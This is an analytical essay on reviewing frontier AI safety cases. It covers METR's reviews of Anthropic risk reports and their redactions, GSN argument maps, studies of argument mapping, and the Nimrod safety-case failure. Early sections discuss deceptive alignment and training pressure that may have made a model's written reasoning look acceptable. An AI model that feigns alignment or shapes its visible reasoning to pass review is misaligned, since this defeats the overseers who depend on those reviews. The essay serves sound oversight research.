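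But redactions are only part of what the public doesn't see. METR dropped three of its objections in March after Anthropic answered them in private. It also learned that an automated scan for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments, and that people had done a basic check of those instead. In March, METR wrote that all five employees with higher survey answers had changed them. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question.

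In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic replied that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Rearranging the argument would not have revealed the error, because Anthropic itself had the fact wrong. METR found it by asking a precise question of people who could check the answer.

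Withholding became a much bigger obstacle in November. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR had been able to say that no redactions mattered to its conclusions apart from those it noted.

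The public version of a safety report can state a claim more confidently than the private version, and an argument map of the public version would reproduce that confidence. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction than before (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

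A map could still make redaction less damaging. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who withholds evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. On a map, the developer could put a marked placeholder where the evidence belongs. The public would then know which claims depend on material that only the reviewers have seen. METR did something similar in November by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

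Redaction also gives the developer some control over the review. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's reviews in March and May. Anthropic didn't use this right, although METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how two models differed. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

### A GSN case for catastrophic risk

Feakins and colleagues, who criticised the cyber template, also drew a GSN argument to show what they would prefer. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument beneath it covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide the control of a hazard into development, deployment and the period after deployment, and trace each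 resulting goal down to evidence. Markers show where a developer would have to fill in details or justify its confidence.

The division by stage would have been useful in METR's 2025 review. If the developer's argument had included a branch on training, the developer would have had to cite evidence about how it treated the model's written reasoning, and might have found its mistake before METR asked. Barrett and colleagues wanted something similar from DeepMind. One of their three counter-cases was about the lack of evidence on how the company manages changes, staff competence and safety decisions.

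The example's goal is wider than its argument, which is the same fault that the reviewers found at the top of DeepMind's case. Controlling two hazards doesn't rule out catastrophe from a third, such as the runaway research that worried METR. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that these are two of many possible hazards, and they present the argument as an illustration. Its evidence is published research from across the field, not results for a particular model, and they didn't test whether reviewers could find faults in the argument.

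### How much structure to ask for

The UK AI Security Institute has left open how much structure is ideal in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that its researchers also haven't settled which notation to use or what the top-level goal should be. Some critics would ask for less structure because they think safety cases distort their authors' thinking.

The faults in these reviews that a map would have exposed were mostly near the top of the argument, where a few broad claims together had to support a conclusion about catastrophe, while those it would have missed were mostly in questionnaires, test designs and training records. A developer could therefore map the main claims on a page or two, write a side-claim for every step, and leave the evidence in prose, with a link from each claim. This would take far less work than mapping all 186 pages of a risk report. Reviewers would still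 need access to the evidence and would still spend most of their time on it.

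## Whether readers understand a map better than text

Reviewers mostly read arguments someone else wrote, so a map has to help them as readers. In several experiments, people who studied an argument as a map remembered more of it a few minutes later, but there is no good evidence that they understood it better. People answering questions about security risks did better with tables than with diagrams. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison in which some reviewers look for flaws in a GSN or CAE map while others look for the same flaws in prose.

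### Why a map might be easier to read

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) argue in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* that maps reduce cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. Text presents a branching argument in a single sequence, so someone who reads an objection on page 40 of a report may have to remember, or go back and find, the claim it concerns on page 12. Working out the structure takes attention away from the content. A map puts each claim next to the reasons and objections that bear on it, and often colours the two differently. Readers may also remember the map both as words and as a picture.

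But maps also have drawbacks. Readers have to learn the symbols, as Heavner and Holloway pointed out. They may also have to switch repeatedly between the diagram and a separate document, and Dwyer and colleagues cite research showing that such switching impedes learning. The maps in their experiments avoided this problem by containing the whole argument. A GSN map usually doesn't avoid it, because it refers to the evidence without including it.

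### What readers remember

Dwyer and colleagues ran three experiments with first-year university students, who had all attended an introductory lecture on argument mapping. In the first, 131 students had 10 minutes to study a 30-claim argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. In the second, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument of 30 or 50 claims about whether aggression has biological causes, and 199 of them took the test again a week later.

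In the third experiment, 136 students read a 30-claim text about the right to bear arms and then worked on it for 20 minutes. One group filled in 12 blank boxes in a map, another filled in 12 blank lines in an indented outline, and the third summarised the text on a blank page.

The recall tests gave students a claim followed by "because" or "but" and asked them to supply the missing reason or objection. The average scores were:

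| Test | Text | Outline | Map | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lecture hall | 5.8 | – | 8.0 | 28 |
| First experiment, alone in a booth | 4.3 | – | 6.2 | 28 |
| Second experiment, 30 claims, same day | 7.8 | – | 10.8 | 24 |
| Second experiment, 30 claims, a week later | 6.3 | – | 7.6 | 24 |
| Second experiment, 50 claims, same day | 5.3 | – | 6.5 | 24 |
| Second experiment, 50 claims, a week later | 3.9 | – | 4.1 | 24 |
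| Third experiment, same day | 4.8 (summary) | 7.8 | 9.4 | 24 |

Students who used maps remembered significantly more on the same day in all three experiments. A week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test may also have favoured the maps slightly, since "because" and "but" are the kind of labels such maps put on their arrows.

In the third experiment, the map group did not do significantly better than the outline group. Both did better than the summary group, but the summary group started from a blank page, while the others received a structure with 18 of the 30 claims already in place. Dwyer and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy may matter more than the spatial layout. If so, the structured prose that Holloway prefers would give readers most of the benefit without the boxes and arrows.

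*Software engineering whispers* (Jolak, Savary-Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to the idea that readers understand a map better than text. In the study, 240 students explained or received an explanation of a software design, using either a diagram or a text. The diagram led to better recall of details and more active discussion. But recall and discussion also improved over the original text when the researchers reorganised it and added reasons for the design choices. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better organisation.

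### What readers understand

Dwyer and colleagues tested comprehension only in their first experiment. Students judged whether each of 12 statements from the argument supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. Map readers averaged about 6.6 correct answers and text readers about 7.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Guessing would have given an average of 6, so neither group seems to have understood much. An earlier study by the same researchers also found better memory with maps but no improvement in comprehension.

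This is surprising, because a map shows which items are reasons and which are objections. But a reason that supports an objection counts against the main claim, and the reader has to follow the links up to that claim to see this. A reviewer of a safety case has to do the same whenever someone answers a defeater with another defeater.

Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on memorising because they expected a test, or that they had too little practice with maps. Either could be true. A real benefit would also be hard to detect with a test on which almost everyone scores close to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence against maps, but it isn't evidence that they help people understand arguments.

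### Tables against diagrams

Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, in *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, tested whether people could extract correct information from a security risk assessment presented in tables or in CORAS diagrams, which use icons for things like threats and weaknesses. In their first study, 69 students each used one format. In the second, 83 students used both, for different scenarios. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, then ran a similar experiment online with 61 professionals, who averaged more than nine years of work experience. They added a third format, which replaced each icon in the diagram with a plain box and a text label such as "threat".

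Participants could look at the table or diagram while they answered. One question was which attack scenarios a cybercriminal could use against the confidentiality of customer data. The researchers measured *precision*, the share of the listed items that were correct, and what they called *recall*, the share of the correct items that the participant listed. "Completeness" is a clearer name here for the second measure, which doesn't test memory. If there are four correct items and a participant lists three items, two of which are correct, precision is 2/3 and completeness is 2/4.

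| Participants | Measure | Table | Labelled diagram | Icon diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Precision | 86% | – | 80% |
| | Completeness | 89% | – | 73% |
| 83 students | Precision | 92% | – | 82% |
| | Completeness | 88% | – | 68% |
| 61 professionals | Precision | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| | Completeness | 92% | 77% | 62% |

The students scored higher with tables each time, especially on completeness. A reviewer who finds only 62% of the claims that depend on a doubtful test could badly underestimate how much the doubt weakens the safety case. Scores fell more with tables than with diagrams on complicated questions, but were still higher with tables.

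Text labels seem to have closed about half of the gap between the icon diagram and the table. The researchers judged the labelled diagram equivalent to the table for precision, although the table was clearly better for completeness. Each group had only about 20 people, and the gain in completeness from labels didn't pass the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were making several comparisons. They also had to discard five of the twelve questions because the diagram versions used names from the table. The evidence for labels is therefore only suggestive, but adding the word "assumption" to an oval marked "A" takes almost no effort.

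These questions suited tables. Participants could answer many of them by finding the right row using one column and reading the answer in another, and the table repeated information so that each attack had its own row. An argument is harder to fit into rows because its branches have different lengths. Still, reviewers need to look things up. METR's tables of Anthropic's claims didn't show that three routes to sabotage relied on the same alignment assessment. A "relies on" column would have let readers find all three.

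Diagrams did better in some other experiments. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) added risk information to threat diagrams as either graphics or text. Participants understood both versions equally well but took 23% less time per task with the graphics. Both versions were diagrams, so the result is weak evidence about replacing a diagram with prose.

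### Diagrams of safety standards

De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, used material closer to a safety case. They took two-page excerpts from a standard for aircraft software and one for railway software, and drew the requirements as object diagrams in UML, a family of diagrams that software engineers use. Sixteen undergraduates each answered seven questions about one standard from its text and seven about the other from a diagram. To answer fully, they had to identify 11 requirements or related items in each.

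The researchers combined precision *P* and completeness *R* into a single score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The average score was 17% higher with diagrams and the score per minute was 15% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the researchers' earlier pilot, the score per minute was 24% *lower* with diagrams, though they thought problems with the design might explain that.

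None of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams helped them understand how concepts were related, but seven disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. Information about when a requirement applies seemed clearer in the text, so de la Vara and colleagues suggest combining diagrams with tables.

### Looking for flaws

A reader can remember every claim in Model M's safety case and correctly explain how the claims are connected without noticing that the testers made too few attempts. Finding flaws is a separate task, and the most important one in a review. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found that logical fallacies were common.

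In 2008, Holloway knew of no experiment comparing notations for safety arguments. There still seems to be no controlled test in which participants look for flaws in GSN or CAE arguments and in prose ones. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports an experiment on notation, but it concerned argument structure rather than how well reviewers find faults.

The closest evidence comes from software engineering, and it doesn't consistently favour diagrams. Jolak and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Meliá and colleagues, who asked students to find five errors in a software model written as text and five in one drawn as a diagram. The students found significantly more errors in the text and finished sooner, but they preferred the diagram. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoisl and colleagues that compared three ways of writing software tests,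 using tasks that included detecting errors. Participants who used a semi-structured natural language were faster and more accurate than those who used a diagram or a fully structured text. Hoisl and colleagues suggested that the diagrams became hard to understand as the tests became more complex.

Adding a diagram to a text has had mixed effects. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments on people checking software requirements. In Albayrak's, people with diagrams reported more defects but no more correct ones, so the diagrams may have increased false alarms. In Ghafory's, people with diagrams reported fewer incorrect faults and about as many correct ones, in less time.

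In their own experiment, Broccia and colleagues had 38 master's students check requirements against a list of quality criteria, once with text alone and once with text plus a UML sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system interact. They also measured the students' working memory and their ability to rotate objects mentally. Students who scored highly on both were worse at detecting violations when they had the diagram, but better at explaining the violations they found. This doesn't fit the simple idea that diagrams help by reducing the load on memory. But the pattern is complicated and the group was small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone chooses reviewers by their spatial skills.

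Whether readers notice that something is missing may depend on what the format draws their attention to. In experiments by Stålhane and Sindre, which Labunets and colleagues also summarise, people looked for hazards in a planned system. Those who read text were better at identifying threats related to the system's functions and its users' behaviour, while those who used sequence diagrams were better at identifying threats from its internal workings. A map of Model M's argument would draw attention to the developer's claims, so a reviewer looking for a missing route to harm might do better with a description of how an attack unfolds.

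### From thirty claims to several hundred

The reading experiments used short material. In Dwyer and colleagues' study, the advantage of maps over text on the same day was 3.1 points with 30 claims and 1.2 points with 50, although the change could have been due to chance. They had expected maps to help more with larger arguments, because text would put more load on readers. A map with several hundred claims won't fit legibly on one screen, so a claim and its support may be far apart, as they can be in text. That would remove one of the main reasons to expect a map to be easier to read.

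The students also studied for only 25 minutes at most, whereas DeepMind's outside reviewers worked about a day a week for three months. Reviewers with that much time can learn a notation properly, which should make maps more useful to them. But they can also reread the document, so remembering more of it after ten minutes matters little. Memory still helps reviewers notice when claims in different chapters contradict each other, but the memory advantage of maps had mostly disappeared after a week.

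The evidence so far supports developers providing a clear hierarchy, text labels and a searchable table of dependencies more than it supports insisting on a diagram. An outline could include all three. A diagram of the top few levels may still be a useful overview, since it would be no larger than those researchers have tested.

A proper test would give reviewers the same argument in one of three formats, a GSN diagram, a labelled outline or ordinary prose. The claims would need the same wording in each, since a map with an extra side-claim might do better because it contained more information. The experimenters would plant several kinds of flaw, such as Model M's low number of attempts and a missing branch, and count the flaws found and the false alarms. Holloway asked which is worse, an argument that wrongly convinces people or one that fails to convince them of something true. Wrongly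 convincing reviewers is probably worse when the model is dangerous, so the experimenters should give missed flaws more weight than false alarms.

The test would also need more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose reviewers find a flaw with probability *p*₁ = 0.5 in prose and *p*₂ = 0.6 in a map. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviewers needed for each format is roughly:

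*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 384

Planting ten flaws in each argument could cut this to about 40 if finding one flaw were independent of finding another. But good reviewers tend to find more flaws of every kind, so the real number would be between 40 and the original figure.

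## Whether making maps improves reasoning

Reviewers can also draw the map themselves if the developer supplied only prose or if they want to check their own reading of the argument. Students who spent a semester mapping arguments became better at reasoning, but they also got a lot of practice and feedback, which may have helped more than the diagrams did. A trial that taught some students to draw maps and others to write outlines found no significant difference between the two groups.

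### The Princeton seminar

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. Each week, students worked in groups of two or three to turn passages from philosophy papers into maps. They then mapped more passages for homework and revised their maps after instructors commented on them. The instructors rarely explained the readings. Students were meant to practice for at least ten hours a week, including homework.

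The maps had two features that would suit a safety review. A bracket grouped claims that support a conclusion only when taken together, and a dashed border marked an unstated assumption. In a map of Model M's case, claims (a), (b) and (c) would share a bracket, and "the testers made as many attempts as an attacker would" would have a dashed border. But someone drawing the map could still miss that assumption. The instructors often had to correct students who had left out important assumptions or treated joint claims as separate reasons.

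Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted a place when the seminar was full. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. The difference between these gains had an effect size of 0.71 standard deviations. Cullen and colleagues liken the seminar students' improvement to the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 US law school.

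The LSAT's passages and questions were very different from the seminar's, so the students had learned something they could use elsewhere. Training in mapping might therefore help safety reviewers even when they are reading a safety case written in prose.

The seminar students also wrote better essays. In one semester, all 15 of them wrote on the same topics as students in a large philosophy lecture course. A grader scored the 15 essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course on three nine-point scales, without knowing who had written each essay or what the study was about. The seminar students averaged 6.7 for structure against the lecture students' 5.3, 6.9 against 5.5 for presenting the arguments accurately, and 7.5 against 5.8 for understanding them. The overall effect size was 0.87, but with only 15 seminar essays, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to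 1.5.

Princeton's enrolment rules prevented the researchers from assigning students to the seminar at random. The seminar students started with slightly lower LSAT scores, and people who score low on a first test tend to gain more on the next. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, later reanalysed the data using several methods that compare students with similar traits, such as sex, type of degree subject and score on the SAT, a college admission test. Their estimates of the advantage ranged from 1.38 to 1.66 questions, close to the original. But they also found that an unmeasured trait could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant if it made one of two otherwise similar students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar. For example, students who felt weak at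 logic might have been keener to enrol and also had more to gain. This seems less likely because much of the comparison group had wanted to enrol too, but the data can't rule it out.

Even if this study had been randomised, it couldn't have shown that the maps caused the gain. The seminar gave its students diagrams, many hours of practice and personal feedback, while the comparison students took ordinary Princeton courses with no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gain came from the diagrams. They were already running laboratory experiments that taught some people with diagrams and others with prose.

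### Maps against outlines

*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) describes a trial at Galway that came closer to isolating the effect of the diagram. The 81 psychology students either learned argument mapping, learned to write hierarchical outlines, or served as controls. All took a critical thinking test before and after the eight-week course.

Both the mapping group and the outlining group finished ahead of the control group on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also finished ahead of it on evaluation, and the outlining group on analysis. The mapping and outlining groups didn't differ significantly from each other on any measure. The mapping group's failure to beat the control group on analysis is a little surprising, since mapping is supposed to teach people to take arguments apart.

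The trial was too small to show that the two methods are equally good. If each group had 27 students, the smallest effect size that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/27) ≈ 0.76

Maps could therefore have had a moderate advantage that the trial missed. But the result suggests that people can get much of the benefit without boxes and arrows. Students who write an outline also have to separate the claims and decide which supports which. In the reading experiments, too, students who filled in an outline remembered about as much as those who filled in a map. A reviewer who would rather type an outline than draw a map probably loses little.

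### Van Gelder's case for practice with feedback

Tim van Gelder ran some of the early studies of mapping courses at the University of Melbourne, where his project also developed mapping software. His *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Many of the studies were unpublished, and he described the analysis as work in progress. The average effect size was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses, where mapping was the main activity, students had a lot of homework, and the instructors were skilled mappers.

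Students also improve without such courses. Van Gelder cites a pooled estimate of 0.11 for an ordinary semester at university, which leaves a gain of about 0.6 for the mapping courses. He also cites 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general, and subtracting that instead leaves about 0.36, or 0.51 for the intensive courses. These subtractions are rough because the estimates come from different students, teachers and tests. A better study would randomly assign many students to two courses that differed only in their use of maps, but van Gelder wrote that nobody had done this.

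The measured effect of mapping also depends on the test. According to Cullen and colleagues, most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which they consider a poor measure. In some studies of mapping courses, students took both that test and LSAT questions, and the effect on the LSAT was a third as large. The Princeton seminar produced a much larger LSAT gain than those courses did. Since all of them taught mapping, something else probably accounts for the difference. Cullen and colleagues point to the seminar's use of real academic texts and its detailed feedback, though the way students enrolled could also have contributed.

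Van Gelder argues that students need gradually harder exercises, with good feedback on each one. Finding the argument in even a short text can be surprisingly difficult, including for philosophers. The feedback has to come from people who are good at mapping, and he considers the shortage of such people a key obstacle to wider use.

Students who use mapping software still need a teacher. In their chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and van Gelder warn that mapping programs don't check what people type into the boxes. Without an instructor, students may put several claims in one box, or a fragment that is neither true nor false. An untrained mapper could easily make the first mistake in a safety review. Anthropic ran two claims together in its argument about large failures, and putting both in one box would leave the map as unclear as the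 prose.

Since then, the number of studies has grown more than their rigour. For *Charting the field*, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) searched for studies of argument mapping in higher education and found 45. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Some used standardised tests and others used course grades, so their results are hard to combine. Sixteen either didn't train students to use the mapping tool or didn't mention any training. The most common subject was English as a foreign language, with eight studies, and more studies used mapping to plan essays or understand texts than to teach reasoning. Chang and colleagues conclude that mapping probably helps in limited, controlled teaching settings, but that the studies are too small and varied to support a general claim.

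### What CREATE tested

Intelligence analysis is closer to auditing than most student exercises are. Analysts weigh incomplete evidence, some of it from unreliable sources, and have to justify a conclusion to a decision-maker. US agencies encourage them to use "structured analytic techniques", set methods for tasks such as comparing rival explanations. But RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether these techniques improved analysis.

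IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to fill this gap with a programme called CREATE, before turning to AI assistance in a later programme, REASON. According to IARPA, CREATE developed online platforms where scattered teams could weigh evidence and challenge each other's assumptions. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists George Mason University, Monash University, the University of Melbourne and Syracuse University as lead contractors.

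IARPA arranged for an independent team to test all four systems, but relied on volunteers who received little compensation. So many dropped out that the experiment ended early without usable data. The programme ended in February 2020, and most of its evidence comes from researchers who tested systems they had built.

#### TRACE and light structure

The Syracuse team's system, TRACE, supports analysts while letting them choose how to proceed. *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2018) reported that a light structure worked better than a rigid one. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a technique that prescribes a fixed order of steps. People using TRACE produced better reasoning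 than either other group.

This counts against making safety reviewers follow a long procedure in strict order. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of the number of attempts while reading Model M's top claim should probably open the logs at once, instead of waiting until the procedure allows it. But the experiment doesn't show that strict rules for the argument itself are harmful. For example, Assurance 2.0 requires every inference step to be deductive, but reviewers can check the steps in any order.

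#### BARD and Bayesian networks

In the Monash team's system, BARD, people draw a Bayesian network. Each item is something uncertain, such as whether a model has an ability or whether it fails a test. An arrow from one item to another means the first directly influences the second, and a table gives the probabilities. When somebody enters new evidence, the software recalculates every other probability.

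The arrows therefore mean something different from those in an argument map. In a network for Model M, an arrow would run from the model's ability to the test result, because the ability affects the result. In an argument map, the test result would support the claim about the model's ability. An argument map also doesn't calculate anything, and it has no probabilities unless somebody adds them.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BARD for people working alone. Over two days in a laboratory, 59 people each worked on three problems, with two and a half hours per problem. Twenty-nine used the software, and 30 used a blank document and general advice on reasoning. The software group earned 48% of the available marks and the other group 32%, an effect size of 0.85. On the questions that explicitly asked for probabilities,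 the software group earned 48% and the other group 20%, an effect size of 1.62.

The two groups had the same time for the problems, but the software group had three and a half hours of training and the other group had one and a half. Cruz and colleagues also assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, which isn't fully random.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, then tested the full system over five weeks. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD, and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Teammates first worked separately, then saw each other's networks and discussed them, and submitted one report. The teams did much better than the people working alone on all three problems, with effect sizes from 1.4 to 2.2. On the first problem, the teams averaged 7.4 marks out of 13, against 3.5 for individuals.

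About half the participants in each group had dropped out by the end, though Korb and colleagues give reasons to think that this didn't favour the teams. They also disguised some reports in the other group's format and found no sign that the format had influenced the markers. A more serious problem is that the experiment compared teams with individuals. Five people are likely to notice more than one person would, whatever software they use. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams using ordinary documents would have matched the BARD teams on these problems, but they didn't test any such teams.

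The problems also suited the software, because they stated the probabilities and people mainly had to combine them correctly. One involved evidence from sources that might share an error, a difficulty that also arises in safety cases. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks Model M is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails a certain test, and a model with it fails 20% of the time. One failure raises the probability that Model M lacks the ability to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. A second failure on an independent test of the same quality raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 96%. But if the second test is a near copy that the model fails for the same reasons, the probability stays at about 83%.

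A Bayesian network handles this correctly if the person building it draws the connection between the tests. That person must first notice the connection, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did by studying its tests, and then find some basis for the probabilities, which a safety case rarely provides.

An earlier experiment by members of the BARD team, which Korb and colleagues summarise, suggests a technique that takes less work. People drew the structure of a network without any probabilities, looked at structures they believed came from teammates, and then revised their own. The revisions were substantially better, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. Safety reviewers could similarly each sketch the developer's argument alone and then compare sketches. If one reviewer had drawn a box for the number of attempts and another hadn't, they would have a reason to check the logs.

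#### A test with professional analysts

The TRACE and BARD studies didn't test plain argument maps, and neither did a study of the Melbourne team's platform, SWARM. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports that groups of professional analysts produced better-reasoned reports on SWARM than with their organisations' usual methods (effect size 1.37). Its use of professional analysts makes it the closest of these studies to a real review, but the platform combined group work with a new technique called "Contending Analyses", so the gain could have come from either. Van Gelder also helped to develop SWARM.

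### Which gains a reviewer could count on

A gain from making maps could come from the diagram, from practice at analysing arguments, or simply from the extra time people spend. Most of these studies gave the more successful group several advantages at once:

| Comparison | What the first group had that the second lacked | Result for the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton seminar or ordinary courses (Cullen and colleagues) | Diagrams, many hours of practice, feedback | 0.71 higher |
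| Galway mapping course or control group | Diagrams, eight weeks of training | Higher on two skills |
| Galway mapping course or outlining course | Diagrams | No significant difference |
| BARD alone or blank document (Cruz and colleagues) | Network diagrams, automatic calculation, two more hours of training | 0.85 higher |
| BARD in teams or office software alone (Korb and colleagues) | Network diagrams, automatic calculation, longer training, teammates | 1.4 to 2.2 higher |

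The evidence is weakest for the diagram itself. In the only comparison where the diagram was the main difference, scores didn't differ significantly. A diagram may still help a reviewer explain an objection to a developer or keep track of a long argument, but these experiments didn't test that.

Part of any improvement probably comes from the extra time spent reading, because someone who maps a report has to read it slowly and decide what each sentence contributes. None of these studies measured this effect separately. A reviewer could also get it without a map, for instance by reading the report twice and making notes. Mapping takes hours, and a reviewer could find the flaw in Model M's case more easily by spending one of those hours on the test logs.

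Mapping is most likely to improve a reviewer's reasoning if the reviewer has already practised it with feedback. The most intensive courses produced the largest gains, and the Princeton students improved on questions unlike those they had practised. The evidence isn't conclusive, since intensive courses also take more time and tend to have better teachers. An auditor who first tries mapping when the safety case arrives shouldn't expect the same benefit as someone who has had their maps corrected for 12 weeks.

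Safety reviewers may find it hard to get this kind of feedback at work, because they usually won't learn that they missed a flaw unless someone else notices it or something goes wrong. An audit firm or government institute could train them on old or invented safety cases with planted flaws, then show them what they missed. It could also have some trainees use maps and others use outlines, and record which group found more flaws.

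## How safety cases and their maps mislead

A safety case can make people more confident in a dangerous system than they would have been without one. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's fleet of Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire and exploded in 2006, about two years after the manufacturer handed over the case. Most of what went wrong with that case could have happened with any kind of document, but argument maps also have their own weaknesses. For instance, reviewers can't see from the map that a branch is missing if nobody thought of it.

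### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air on a routine mission. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher.

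The danger began with design changes from the 1960s onwards that put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. In the 1970s and 1980s, people came to accept fuel leaks as normal. By the early 2000s the aircraft were ageing and flying more, and the RAF kept postponing their retirement. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to notice the risk.

BAE Systems wrote the case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at their base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified"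 in the finished case. Hazard H73, which destroyed XV230, carried both labels.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems misled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into thinking it had completed the task. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who headed the ministry's team, told the inquest that a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault contained mistakes.

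Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had led to "paper safety", a culture in which people produced documents instead of making equipment safer. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, partly to justify their invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and assessed old aircraft as originally designed, which left out the effects of age.

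### Separating the organisation from the format

The ministry was poorly placed to supervise anyone. A chapter of the review, hosted by the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, describes "deep organisational trauma" from constant cuts and reorganisation between 1998 and 2006. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that such problems made it harder for the project team to do its job while it was preparing the safety case.

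BAE Systems had listed hazard H73 and correctly labelled it as open, so the format doesn't explain why people missed it. The people who accepted the case either didn't read that part or didn't act on it. Haddon-Cave named four especially troubling features of the Nimrod case: the outsourcing, the exclusion of the people who used the aircraft, the careless sign-off and the unresolved hazards. None of them concerns notation, and they would have done as much damage to a prose report or a spreadsheet as to a diagram.

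A map with strict rules might have made the sign-off harder. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the open hazards would have left the top claim visibly unsupported, but only if BAE Systems had entered the 40% honestly. Its handover presentation gives little reason to think it would have.

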